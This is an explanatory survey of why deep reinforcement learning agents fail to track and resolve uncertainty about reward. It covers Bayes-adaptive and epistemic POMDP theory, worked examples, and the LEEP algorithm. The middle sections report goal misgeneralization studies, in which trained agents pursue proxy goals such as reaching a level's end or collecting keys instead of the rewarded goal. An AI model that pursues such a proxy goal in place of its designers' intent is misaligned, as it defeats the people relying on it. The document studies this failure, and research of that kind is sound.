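# Why deep reinforcement learning agents struggle to reason about uncertainty over reward and to act to resolve it

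## What it means to be uncertain about reward and to act on it

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In deep RL, the agent stores what it learns in a neural network. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that turns events into numbers, and the agent receives the numbers without seeing the rule. Usually more than one rule fits the numbers. Suppose a simulated racing car earns a point each time it crosses the finish line, and on every track so far the line has been under a red banner. "Cross the line" and "pass under the banner" fit those rewards equally well, and the agent can learn which is right only on a track where the line and the banner are in different places.

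A reward hypothesis is a reward function that fits the rewards seen so far. (In RL, the term also refers to the claim that reward can express every goal.) An ideal agent would keep track of competing hypotheses, weigh them by the evidence, and try to find out which is right when the answer is worth the effort. Trained agents often act on one hypothesis as if no other existed.

### Agents, tasks and returns

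At each step the agent observes something and picks an action according to a rule called its policy, which is usually a neural network. The aim is a high return, the sum of rewards over time, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward more for every step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, so an agent trained that way has no reason to learn anything for later use.

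The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action) and a reward function R(s, a). Given the current state, earlier history has no effect on what follows. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) illustrates the model with a racing game. The state contains the picture of the track, the car's speed and the time elapsed; the actions are steering, speed and braking; the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. A discount factor below 1 makes a fast finish better than a slow one.

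In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot observe part of the state. Murphy's example is a maze in which the agent sees only what lies in front of it. It could see the same view of a door from many places, and each place may call for a different move, so choosing well depends on the whole history of what the agent has seen and done. The agent can condense that history into a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

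Uncertainty about reward can be modelled the same way. The hidden part is the reward function, which stays fixed throughout the task while the agent's knowledge of it changes. Some authors call a task with fixed hidden parameters an epistemic POMDP.

Epistemic uncertainty here means uncertainty from lack of data. More data can remove it, but cannot remove randomness in the task. For example, an agent might flip a coin of unknown bias that pays 1 for heads. If it starts out treating every bias as equally likely, it expects heads half the time, with a standard deviation of 0.29 on the bias. After 70 heads in 100 flips, Bayes' rule puts the bias at about 0.70, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Most of the epistemic uncertainty is gone, but the coin will still land tails about three times in ten, and ten thousand more flips would not change that. An agent that confuses the two kinds of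 uncertainty may keep testing a coin it already understands because the results vary, or it may attribute to chance a pattern that one more observation would have explained.

### Three abilities that come apart

To act well under uncertainty about reward, an agent has to keep several reward hypotheses available, shift weight among them as evidence comes in, and choose actions that tell them apart when doing so is worthwhile. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others, though people who ask whether an agent "reasons about uncertainty" tend to treat them as one.

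*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes two simple agents that differ in whether they represent uncertainty. The first is a simplified version of DQN, a well-known deep RL agent for arcade games, and keeps one estimate of how much return each action will bring. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it acts at random. This agent explores, but it has no rival hypotheses to distinguish between, so its random actions are as likely to address a settled question as an open one. The second agent trains an ensemble of such estimates on randomly perturbed data and uses the spread among them to represent the range of plausible answers. If the ensemble were frozen after training, it would still contain several hypotheses but could not shift weight from one to another.

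The most instructive case is what control theorists call certainty equivalence, in which the agent has the first two abilities in full and none of the third. The agent keeps a proper belief, computes the average task that the belief implies, acts as if that average were the truth, observes what happens, and updates by Bayes' rule. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, trace the method to a 1965 report by Cozzolino and colleagues, who already recognized that it does not trade immediate gain against information. If a very good course of action looked bad at the start, the agent may never collect the data that would correct the impression. This can happen even when the agent updates its belief correctly throughout, because the wrong hypothesis and the right one predict the same results for everything it actually does.

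### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

All three abilities fit into one decision problem, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which makes the agent's belief part of the state. The state becomes the pair (s, b), where s is the situation in the ordinary sense and b(R) is the probability the agent gives to each reward hypothesis R. You and Kurniawati (2025), in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*, call such a pair a hyper-state. After the agent takes action a in state s and receives reward r, the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

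b′(R) ∝ b(R) p(r | s, a, R)

In words, the new weight of a hypothesis is its old weight times the probability with which it predicted the reward that came, rescaled so that the weights sum to one. The value of a hyper-state, meaning the best return the agent can expect from there on, is then

V(s, b) = max over a of E[ r + γ V(s′, b′) ]

The expectation averages over the hypotheses by weight, and over the rewards and next states that each predicts. A policy that attains this maximum is Bayes-optimal, meaning it earns the highest expected return under the prior, the belief the agent started with.

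On the right-hand side, b′ is the agent's belief after it acts and observes a reward. The agent can compute how each possible reward would change its belief, so the value of an action already includes what the agent will learn from it and how it can use that knowledge later. Learning a result adds to V only if some possible result would change a later choice; otherwise the agent will not give up any reward to learn it. The gain appears in V(s′, b′), and the agent weighs it against the reward it gives up now. In *Knowledge is reward* (2021), the same property appears as high values for belief states in which the agent has precise information about how to collect reward.

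Exploration in the Bayes-adaptive MDP therefore needs no bonus. Many practical methods do add one, an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the Bayes-adaptive MDP to define such bonuses from the agent's belief. But somebody has to set the size of a bonus. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, observe that early behaviour depends heavily on the exact bonus, and that sophisticated prior knowledge is hard to translate into one. In the Bayes-adaptive MDP, the prior directly shapes how the agent explores.

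Duff and Barto credit the basic idea to Bellman and Kalaba (1959) and consider the conflict between exploring and exploiting "resolved, in principle" under a Bayesian approach. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (Silver, 1963) dropped the assumption that the decision-maker knows the rewards exactly. For the general formulation, *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) refers readers to Martin's *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967) and Duff's dissertation *Optimal learning* (2002), whose subtitle includes the term "Bayes-adaptive". Much of this literature treats the transition probabilities as uncertain and the reward function as known, but the construction is the same when the reward function is unknown or when both are.

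### A safe action and a risky one

To illustrate the equations, suppose an agent has two actions and 10 steps, with no discounting. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 each time. The risky action gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns probability 0.4 to its giving 1. Trying the risky action once reveals which is true.

An agent that acts on the likelier hypothesis assumes the risky action is worthless, so it plays safe on all ten steps and earns 5.0. A certainty-equivalence agent also plays safe and earns 5.0, but it does so because the risky action pays 0.4 on average, which is less than the safe action's 0.5. It never tries the risky action, so its belief stays at 0.4 throughout.

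If the agent instead tries the risky action once, it can use the result to choose its later actions. With probability 0.4, it earns 1 at all ten steps. With probability 0.6, it earns nothing at the first step and 0.5 at each of the other nine. Its expected total is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 × 0.5 = 6.7. Compared with earning 0.5 at every step, trying the risky action lowers the expected reward by 0.1 at the first step (0.4 instead of 0.5) and raises it by 1.8 over the next nine.

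Whether the agent should test the risky action depends on how many steps remain. With one step left, testing gives an expected reward of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for not testing, so it is a mistake. With two steps left, testing is better, at 1.1 compared with 1.0. In general, with n steps left, testing is better whenever the probability that the risky action is good exceeds 1/(n + 1). With ten steps left, that threshold is about 9 per cent.

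The threshold makes it hard to judge an agent's reasoning by its behaviour. A Bayes-optimal agent with ten steps would never try the risky action if its prior gave that action a 5 per cent chance. Failure to explore is therefore evidence of poor reasoning only if one knows roughly what the agent had reason to expect and how long it had to use what it learned. Successful exploration is not reliable evidence of good reasoning either, because the fixed rule "try the risky action once, stay with it if it turns out well, otherwise play safe" earns the full 6.7 without using any probabilities.

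An agent that knows the truth from the start would average 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.0. The Bayes-optimal agent averages 0.3 less because it has to find out by trying. Guez and colleagues make the general point that a Bayesian agent can't expect to do better than an agent that knows the task.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The example is easy because one try resolves all the uncertainty. Duff and Barto describe a slightly harder problem, in which an agent divides twenty flips between two coins of unknown bias and tries to get as many heads as possible. Each flip has four possible continuations (two coins, two results), so twenty flips allow 4²⁰ histories, about 1.1 trillion. Each history leads to a belief, and the agent must know the value of each belief before it can choose its first flip. Bellman called this the problem of the expanding grid. Asmuth and Littman (2012), in *Learning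 is planning*, describe the growth as exponential in the amount of history retained and potentially unlimited.

Some problems can be simplified. With coins, only the counts matter, so the trillion histories reduce to 1,771 distinct sets of counts. But an agent that sees camera images and has to consider reward functions of almost any form has no such simple summary of its history. *VariBAD* (2019), which presents a deep learning method for approximating Bayes-optimal behaviour, lists three obstacles that correspond fairly closely to the three abilities. The designer typically does not know the form of the true reward function, so it is unclear which hypotheses to keep. Computing the updated belief is often intractable. Planning over future beliefs is typically intractable even when the current belief is correct.

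Practical methods therefore approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. A popular shortcut is posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis from its belief and acts as if it were true. Guez and colleagues use a closer approximation. Their planner repeatedly draws a task from the current belief and simulates an episode in it, building a search tree whose branches record what the agent would have seen. With unlimited samples, the result converges on the Bayes-optimal policy. On a standard maze problem, the planner collected an average total reward of 965, against 185 for a method that relies on an exploration bonus. On a simpler problem, the double loop, the two methods scored 388 and 386. This is decent evidence that planning over beliefs can help a lot where exploration is hard and very little where it is easy. However, the tasks were small, the researchers supplied the prior, and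 the planner took up to a second and a half per step in the maze.

Deep RL researchers scaled up algorithms and simulators, and mostly ignored the questions of what an agent should find out and what it should give up to do so. Lu and colleagues describe this order of priorities as "computation first, then information." It was a reasonable approach in simulators, where an agent can easily run another million episodes.

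### With reward and without it

So far we have assumed that the agent sees the reward it earns. You and Kurniawati work in this setting. Their agent receives a reward after every action in an unfamiliar task and adapts by updating its belief each time. A wrong belief about reward is then temporary, provided the agent takes the actions that would expose it.

An agent may also be deployed where it cannot observe rewards. Its actions still have better and worse outcomes by the designer's standard, but the factor p(r | s, a, R) drops out of the update. In the safe/risky example, the agent now learns nothing from trying the risky action. Its expected return is 4.0 from ten risky steps and 5.0 from ten safe ones, so the best policy is now to play safe throughout, even though doing so earned 1.7 less than the best policy when rewards were visible.

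Other kinds of evidence can still help, such as an instruction or the answer to a question. If somebody who knows the truth offers to reveal it before the first step, the agent should be willing to give up any amount of reward less than 2.0 for the answer, the difference between 7.0 and 5.0. This difference is the value of information, which is the gain in expected future reward from learning something before choosing. Lu and colleagues give the example of a dialogue agent that is asked how to replace a light bulb and can first ask about the wattage. A good agent therefore experiments when rewards are visible, and otherwise has to ask, look for other clues, or choose something tolerable under every hypothesis it still takes seriously.

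Researchers offer four explanations of why deep RL agents so often neither reason about uncertainty over reward nor act to resolve it. First, training optimizes return on the training tasks, and a policy can score well on them without representing any belief about reward. Second, neural networks estimate their own uncertainty poorly, so an agent that uses these estimates may test the wrong things or stop testing too soon. Third, the training tasks may have been so similar that the same hypothesis about reward was correct in all of them, so considering alternatives did not improve return. Fourth, outcome reward, a single reward for success or failure at the end of an episode, provides little information about which earlier information-gathering step affected the result. All four explanations can apply to the same agent.

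## What trained agents do when past reward fits several goals

When the rewards in training fit several goals, deep RL agents tend to pursue one of them even where it no longer earns reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the reward only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They modified games from Procgen, a suite of simple video games with program-generated levels. Their agents learned from screen images, usually over 100,000 levels. The reward function was correct throughout, and only the levels changed between training and test.

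### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted every reward equally well. When researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

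An agent playing a mouse in a maze behaved much the same way. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when the cheese was moved, the agent still went to the corner. The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed at varying spots in a region around the corner, so that the corner no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

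A second maze removed position as a clue. In training, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. In the test, the agent could choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Both choices were consistent with the training data. The 89 per cent doesn't measure the agent's confidence, because a Bayes-optimal agent that thought the goal was 51 per cent likely to be colour and 49 per cent likely to be shape would also pick the gem whenever the two objects were equally close.

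In the Keys and Chests environment, the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in the training levels, and twice as many keys as chests in the test levels. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

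In this last case, the agent had picked up keys throughout training without being rewarded for them, so a learner that kept a belief about reward would have ruled out the hypothesis that keys give reward. The policy of rushing for keys persisted because it scored well while keys were scarce. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case in a grid world where apples give reward, monsters reduce it, and shields give none but protect against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after the monsters were gone. Goal misgeneralization therefore includes cases where the training data already showed what was rewarded but the policy didn't depend on that information. CoinRun and the two mazes, by contrast, involve real uncertainty over reward.

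### How little the coin mattered

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), which mainly presents an agent that forms rival reward hypotheses, also reports how often this happens. The researchers trained a standard agent as Langosco and colleagues had and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a policy that only ever moves right, with or without jumping, got it in 55.50 per cent. Over so many levels the gap is too large to be chance, but the researchers think the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for it. In one level they show, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

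Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin invisible at test, and the agent earned nearly the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar check and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior.

PPO, the training algorithm in these experiments, trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward to guide the actor's learning. On 950 images from CoinRun, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, the actor went through it and kept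 going right. The actor and critic had learned different proxies from the same rewards in the same training run. This is hard to reconcile with the agent having a single view of what earns reward, even a mistaken one.

### What it means to say that an agent has a goal

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. In the first, the agent is pursuing some reward function. In the second, it is a "device", a fixed rule that maps each observation to an action. They average the path's probability over many candidate reward functions for the first explanation and over many such rules for the second. An agent that earns low reward in the new setting has misgeneralized its goal if its paths are more probable under the first explanation, and has lost its capability if they are more probable under the second.

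In a test on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid, paths that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random after the starting point moved. Calculating this probability is intractable in large environments, so in games like CoinRun the label is based on watching what the agent does.

In Armstrong and colleagues' plainer definition, the agent appears to maximize some other reward function in both training and the new setting, but this looks the same as maximizing the true one only in training. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They also say that the agent need not represent a goal internally, so "goal" here describes behaviour.

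Researchers sometimes apply the label loosely. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study of goal misgeneralization in which the policy is a readable decision tree, which makes it obvious that the agent has not captured the task. But when the goal or the lava around it moves, the agent gets stuck, which is closer to a failure of capability.

### Why one goal wins

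A proxy is a goal that correlates with reward in training but may not do so elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it depends on features that the network learns more readily, or because it is denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often. For example, an agent collects keys earlier and more often than it opens chests. Armstrong and colleagues make the stronger claim that an AI learns the simplest goal compatible with the data. The general tendency of neural networks to learn simple features is called simplicity bias.

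It is hard to know in advance which features are simple for a given network. Colour influenced behaviour more than shape in the maze with the yellow gem, but *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the reverse. Brown and Young trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object such as a red cross, and trained many of them in a second stage with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes per pair. Both studies used convolutional networks, the standard type for images, so the type of network alone doesn't predict which feature will have more influence.

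The choices were also surprisingly orderly, given that the agents were never trained to rank objects. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs. One could read the scores as fixed weights on several hypotheses ("crosses give reward", "red things give reward"), similar to the frozen ensemble described earlier.

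But the scores do not behave quite like a belief. If the reward function is fixed, Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever order the evidence comes in. Brown and Young found that when two training goals shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences. A feature that already had value grew stronger and held back learning about the new feature paired with it. The overall effect of order was fairly small, since a model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as their best model. They used one architecture and trained each agent only once.

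Agents can also keep pursuing a proxy when a sizeable share of training levels separates it from the true goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced misgeneralization by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested smaller and larger shares in three grid worlds. In their versions of the corner maze and Keys and Chests, misgeneralization persisted until about 10 per cent of training levels separated the proxy from the true goal. In a third world, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough. The share needed therefore depends on the environment, and 2 per cent may not be enough.

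An ideal learner would need very little of this evidence. One level with the coin in the middle shows that reward comes at the coin, which rules out the hypothesis that only reaching the end is rewarded. Standard training, however, changes the policy only as far as doing so raises average return. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing elsewhere, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once average return is within 0.01 of the best, it may therefore produce a policy that always goes to the corner.

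Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They prove only that such a policy can count as nearly optimal; whether training finds it depends on the biases of the network and the algorithm. When they instead trained agents more on the levels where they fell furthest short of the best return, the agents usually learned the right goal with a smaller share of levels that separate the goals.

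### Inside a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyses one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 area at the top right. The researchers tested the network in about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. Three distances between the cheese, the fork and the corner predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, so it was not choosing at random.

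About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers laid out like the maze) tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most probable action at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising a single value in one channel often let them send the mouse to a location they chose.

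This network could pursue either goal, and its choice depended on the maze. Some of that pattern fits an agent with fixed weights on both hypotheses, which would tend to go to the nearer target. But the straight-line distance to the cheese affected the choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps, which is the only distance that matters for return in a maze. The network seems to have responded partly to how close the cheese looked.

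*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines the internal states of a language model agent as it moves through a grid world. Probes, which are models that read information out of these states, recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The paper argues that behaviour alone cannot establish how an agent represents its objectives.

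### A missing belief or a missing opportunity

The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues had no opportunity to track a belief about reward, so their failure to do so doesn't show whether deep RL agents can. They were feed-forward networks, which compute each action from the current image and keep no memory of earlier ones. They did no further learning at test, their input did not include the reward, and they had nobody to ask about it. Touching the coin also ended the episode, so an agent could not have used what the touch revealed.

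They could have hedged, though, which takes no memory. Their discount factor was 0.999, so a ten-step detour lowers the value of a reward at the end of the level by about 1 per cent. Ignoring any extra danger, a detour of that length to pick up the coin is worthwhile if there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that the coin is what gives the reward. The agents had no reason from training to put the chance so low. The policy "go to the coin if it is visible, otherwise go right" would have earned full reward in training and worked at test. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues saw jumping against the wall could even have told from the current image that reaching the end was not what gave the reward, because in training the episode always ended when the agent reached the coin there. But it had never seen such an image in training, so it had no reason to learn what the image implied.

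Shah and colleagues ran the closest thing to a fair test. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often showed the correct order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order once the bot was gone, so it had a working memory. It also received its past reward as an input. When the researchers then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a random policy.

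A very strong prior in favour of the partner would not explain this well. If an agent initially thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the partner was wrong, and a penalty was 20 times as likely if it was, then by Bayes' rule the odds that the partner was wrong would be about 8 to 1 after three penalties. The agent behaved as if it had no such estimate to update. However, the partner had always been right in training, so the agent had never gained anything by using penalties to judge it. The experiment is good evidence that the belief was missing, but provides little evidence about whether different training would have produced it.

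Giving an agent a way to ask questions would not solve this problem by itself either. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The model had learned to ask at least one question, even when nothing was unknown.

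To show that an agent lacks a belief about which goal is rewarded, an experiment would need an agent that has memory, observes its own rewards, and was trained on tasks where the correct hypothesis about reward varied. The agent would then have to receive rewards that contradict its current goal early enough in an episode that switching could still increase its total reward. An agent with a usable belief should switch after a few such rewards. It should also test or ask more when many steps remain, and less when the answer would not change its next move. If the agent kept to the old goal, it would either lack the belief or have it and not use it. Behaviour could not distinguish these cases, since the network that Mini and colleagues studied tracked the cheese and still sometimes walked away from it.

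## First explanation: the training objective never asks for a belief

An agent may lack a belief about reward because it never needed one. Standard RL training looks for the policy with the highest average return on the training tasks. The agent repeats those tasks many times, so it can learn exactly what to do in each. After that, it gains nothing by allowing for the possibility that it is wrong. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that this makes trained agents fail on new tasks, even ones from the same distribution as the training tasks. The argument applies to uncertainty about any part of a task, including the reward.

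They illustrate it with a robot zookeeper that has to find and enter the otter enclosure. The robot can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map that shows where the otters are. With practice it learns to read every map in the training zoos, so following the map earns more reward than looking, and the robot comes to rely on it. In a new zoo it may misread the map. If it reads, say, 80 per cent of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, but training has taught it not to, because looking was the worse choice in every training zoo.

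### Repeating the same wrong guess

Ghosh and colleagues also ran an experiment with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent guesses the category of a picture. A correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess gives −1, and the agent has to guess again about the same picture. Here a reward hypothesis is a way of labelling the pictures, since the label determines which guess avoids the penalty.

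On a new picture, a DQN agent trained on this task either guessed correctly at once or gave the same wrong label at every step. One modified version of the agent guessed at random after a wrong first guess, and another tried the labels from most to least likely, eliminating each wrong one. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the unmodified agent did worst on new ones.

The three versions earn the same return on the training pictures, so optimizing return doesn't favor the ones that change their guess. Early in training, the agent does guess wrong and would benefit from switching. But it keeps seeing the same pictures until its first guess is right, and after that its second guess doesn't affect the return. Training discourages gathering information in the zoo, but here it only fails to encourage it, so an agent that switches could still emerge by luck or through the network's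 biases.

More fundamentally, the DQN agent could not have used elimination even if training had rewarded it, because it computed each guess from the picture alone, and the picture stays the same after a wrong guess. *ECHO*, a 2026 paper on language model agents, calls a policy belief-agnostic if the past affects its actions only through the observable state of the task. Because the DQN agent lacked both an incentive to use elimination and a memory of its guesses, the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

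### The price of each strategy

Suppose that, after training, the agent has at most ten guesses to label a new picture, and that the three possible labels have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 given the evidence. The average number of wrong guesses depends on the strategy as follows.

| Strategy | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Elimination, likeliest label first | 0.7 |
| Posterior sampling, with an update after each guess | 0.9 |
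| Likeliest label first, then uniformly at random | 1.5 |
| At random every time, in proportion to √p | 1.9 |
| Uniformly at random every time | 2.0 |
| Likeliest label, but a uniformly random one 10 per cent of the time | 4.2 |
| Likeliest label every time | 5.0 |

Elimination makes no mistakes with probability 0.5, one with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.7. An agent that keeps guessing the most probable label is right from the first guess half the time and otherwise gets all ten guesses wrong.

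The square root comes from asking what an agent without memory should do. Such an agent has to use the same probabilities at every step. If it guesses label i with probability πᵢ, and i is correct, it makes 1/πᵢ − 1 wrong guesses on average when there is no limit. Averaged over the labels, that is

Σ pᵢ/πᵢ − 1

which is smallest when πᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. In the example, the agent should choose the three labels with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. It gives the less likely labels more than their share because being stuck on a wrong guess is so expensive. Even so, it makes nearly three times as many mistakes as an agent that remembers what it has tried.

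This would not matter in ordinary image classification, where the agent guesses only once and its best choice is the most likely label, however uncertain it is. But when the agent can guess repeatedly, it does worse if it discards the alternatives.

### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues describe the general problem as an epistemic POMDP, a task that is partially observable because of the agent's own lack of knowledge. It starts from a prior over possible MDPs, each with its own transition probabilities and rewards. Evidence D from the training tasks updates this prior to a posterior P(M | D). At the start of each episode, one MDP M is drawn from the posterior and stays fixed until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s, the state within M.

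In the guessing task, each M is a labelling that agrees with all the training pictures. If every such labelling gives a new picture the same label, the agent can output that label. Otherwise the correct label is hidden from the agent, even though it sees the whole picture. The construction closely resembles the Bayes-adaptive MDP, but the agent does most of its learning beforehand and can use what it finds out at test time only within a single episode.

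The central result is an equality. If the prior is right, then for any policy π

J(π) in the epistemic POMDP = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

where J_M(π) is the policy's return in M. The right-hand side is the return one should expect at test, given the training evidence. The equality follows almost directly from the definition of a posterior, but it has a practical consequence: a policy is the best possible one for new tasks exactly when it is the best policy for the epistemic POMDP. Standard training solves a different problem, in which the agent knows which tasks it will face. The weak point is the prior, since nobody knows the right one for something like the levels of a video game.

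Results about POMDPs now apply to test performance. The best policy generally needs memory, because the rewards and states seen so far in an episode contain information about M. If the agent has no memory, the best policy is generally partly random. By contrast, a known MDP always has a deterministic, memoryless optimal policy, which is the kind standard training is designed to find.

The best policy may also take actions that are not optimal in any of the candidate MDPs. Suppose an agent has one choice among three doors and two equally likely reward hypotheses. Under one hypothesis, the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives 0, and under the other these are reversed. The middle door gives 0.8 under both. It is never the best door, but the other two average only 0.5. An agent trained on either hypothesis alone would learn not to open the middle door, and an agent that uses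 posterior sampling would never open it either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the loss from following a policy that is optimal in one candidate MDP can be arbitrarily large. This can happen even when the policy is optimal in most of the candidates, because it may lose heavily in the rest.

### Why adding randomness is not enough

Many RL algorithms already make policies somewhat random, often with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over several actions. Ghosh and colleagues show that, for certain goal-reaching tasks, training with an entropy bonus amounts to solving an epistemic POMDP with one particular belief about reward. But they prove that in general the resulting policy can fail as badly as a deterministic one, because the amount of randomness does not depend on what the agent knows.

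In the guessing task, when the label probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, uniform guessing averages 3.0 fewer mistakes than repeating the most likely label. When the agent is 98 per cent sure of one label and gives the other two 1 per cent each, uniform guessing averages about 2.0 mistakes, while repeating the most likely label averages 0.2. Rahme (2022) writes in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* that the randomness in a policy should reflect the agent's uncertainty about its decision. A maze agent should move confidently through mazes like those it knows and vary its moves in mazes where it is unsure of the way.

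### LEEP

Computing a posterior over whole games is rarely feasible, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with a small ensemble. Their algorithm, LEEP, samples the training levels with replacement to make several overlapping sets, and treats each set as one MDP drawn from the posterior. It then trains a separate policy on each set with PPO. The experiments used four policies.

To combine the policies, LEEP gives each action the highest probability that any of them gives it, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If three policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy goes each way half the time. Averaging would give left a probability of 0.7. LEEP's combination is optimistic in that it keeps any action to which at least one policy gives a substantial probability. Training also penalizes each policy for differing from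 the combined policy. Without this penalty, the policies might each do well on their own levels but be impossible to merge into one good policy.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that this scheme can find the best memoryless policy for the sampled MDPs, but only if the penalty has a large enough weight. With rewards no larger than 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and four policies, their condition requires a weight of at least about 3,500. Their experiments used a weight of 1 and a slightly different penalty, so the proof motivates the algorithm but does not guarantee its results.

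They tested LEEP on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each, choosing games where earlier work had found a large gap between training and test performance. Averaged over five runs, LEEP clearly beat PPO with an entropy bonus on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and tied with it on BigFish. LEEP also had a smaller gap between training and test performance in all four games. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO got worse on new levels as training went on and ended below its untrained policy, a decline that LEEP avoided.

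The researchers also removed parts of the algorithm to see which ones mattered. In Maze, an ensemble without the disagreement penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and averaging the policies did worse than combining them optimistically. Distral, a method for learning several tasks at once that also penalizes disagreement, sped up learning on the training levels but did not help on new ones. LEEP's gains therefore did not come just from having more networks.

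However, LEEP's policies have no memory. They can act more randomly where they disagree, but they cannot rule out a move that has already failed, so LEEP can at most approach the fourth row of the table above. These results support the claim that randomness helps in the right places, but they do not test the stronger prediction that the best agent updates a belief during the episode.

### Later tests on Procgen

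*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) tested LEEP on all 16 Procgen games, using the original code and 200 training levels. LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and BigFish and lower on the other 13 games, though some of the differences were small. On Dodgeball, where Ghosh and colleagues had reported a gain, LEEP scored 1.9 and PPO scored 2.2.

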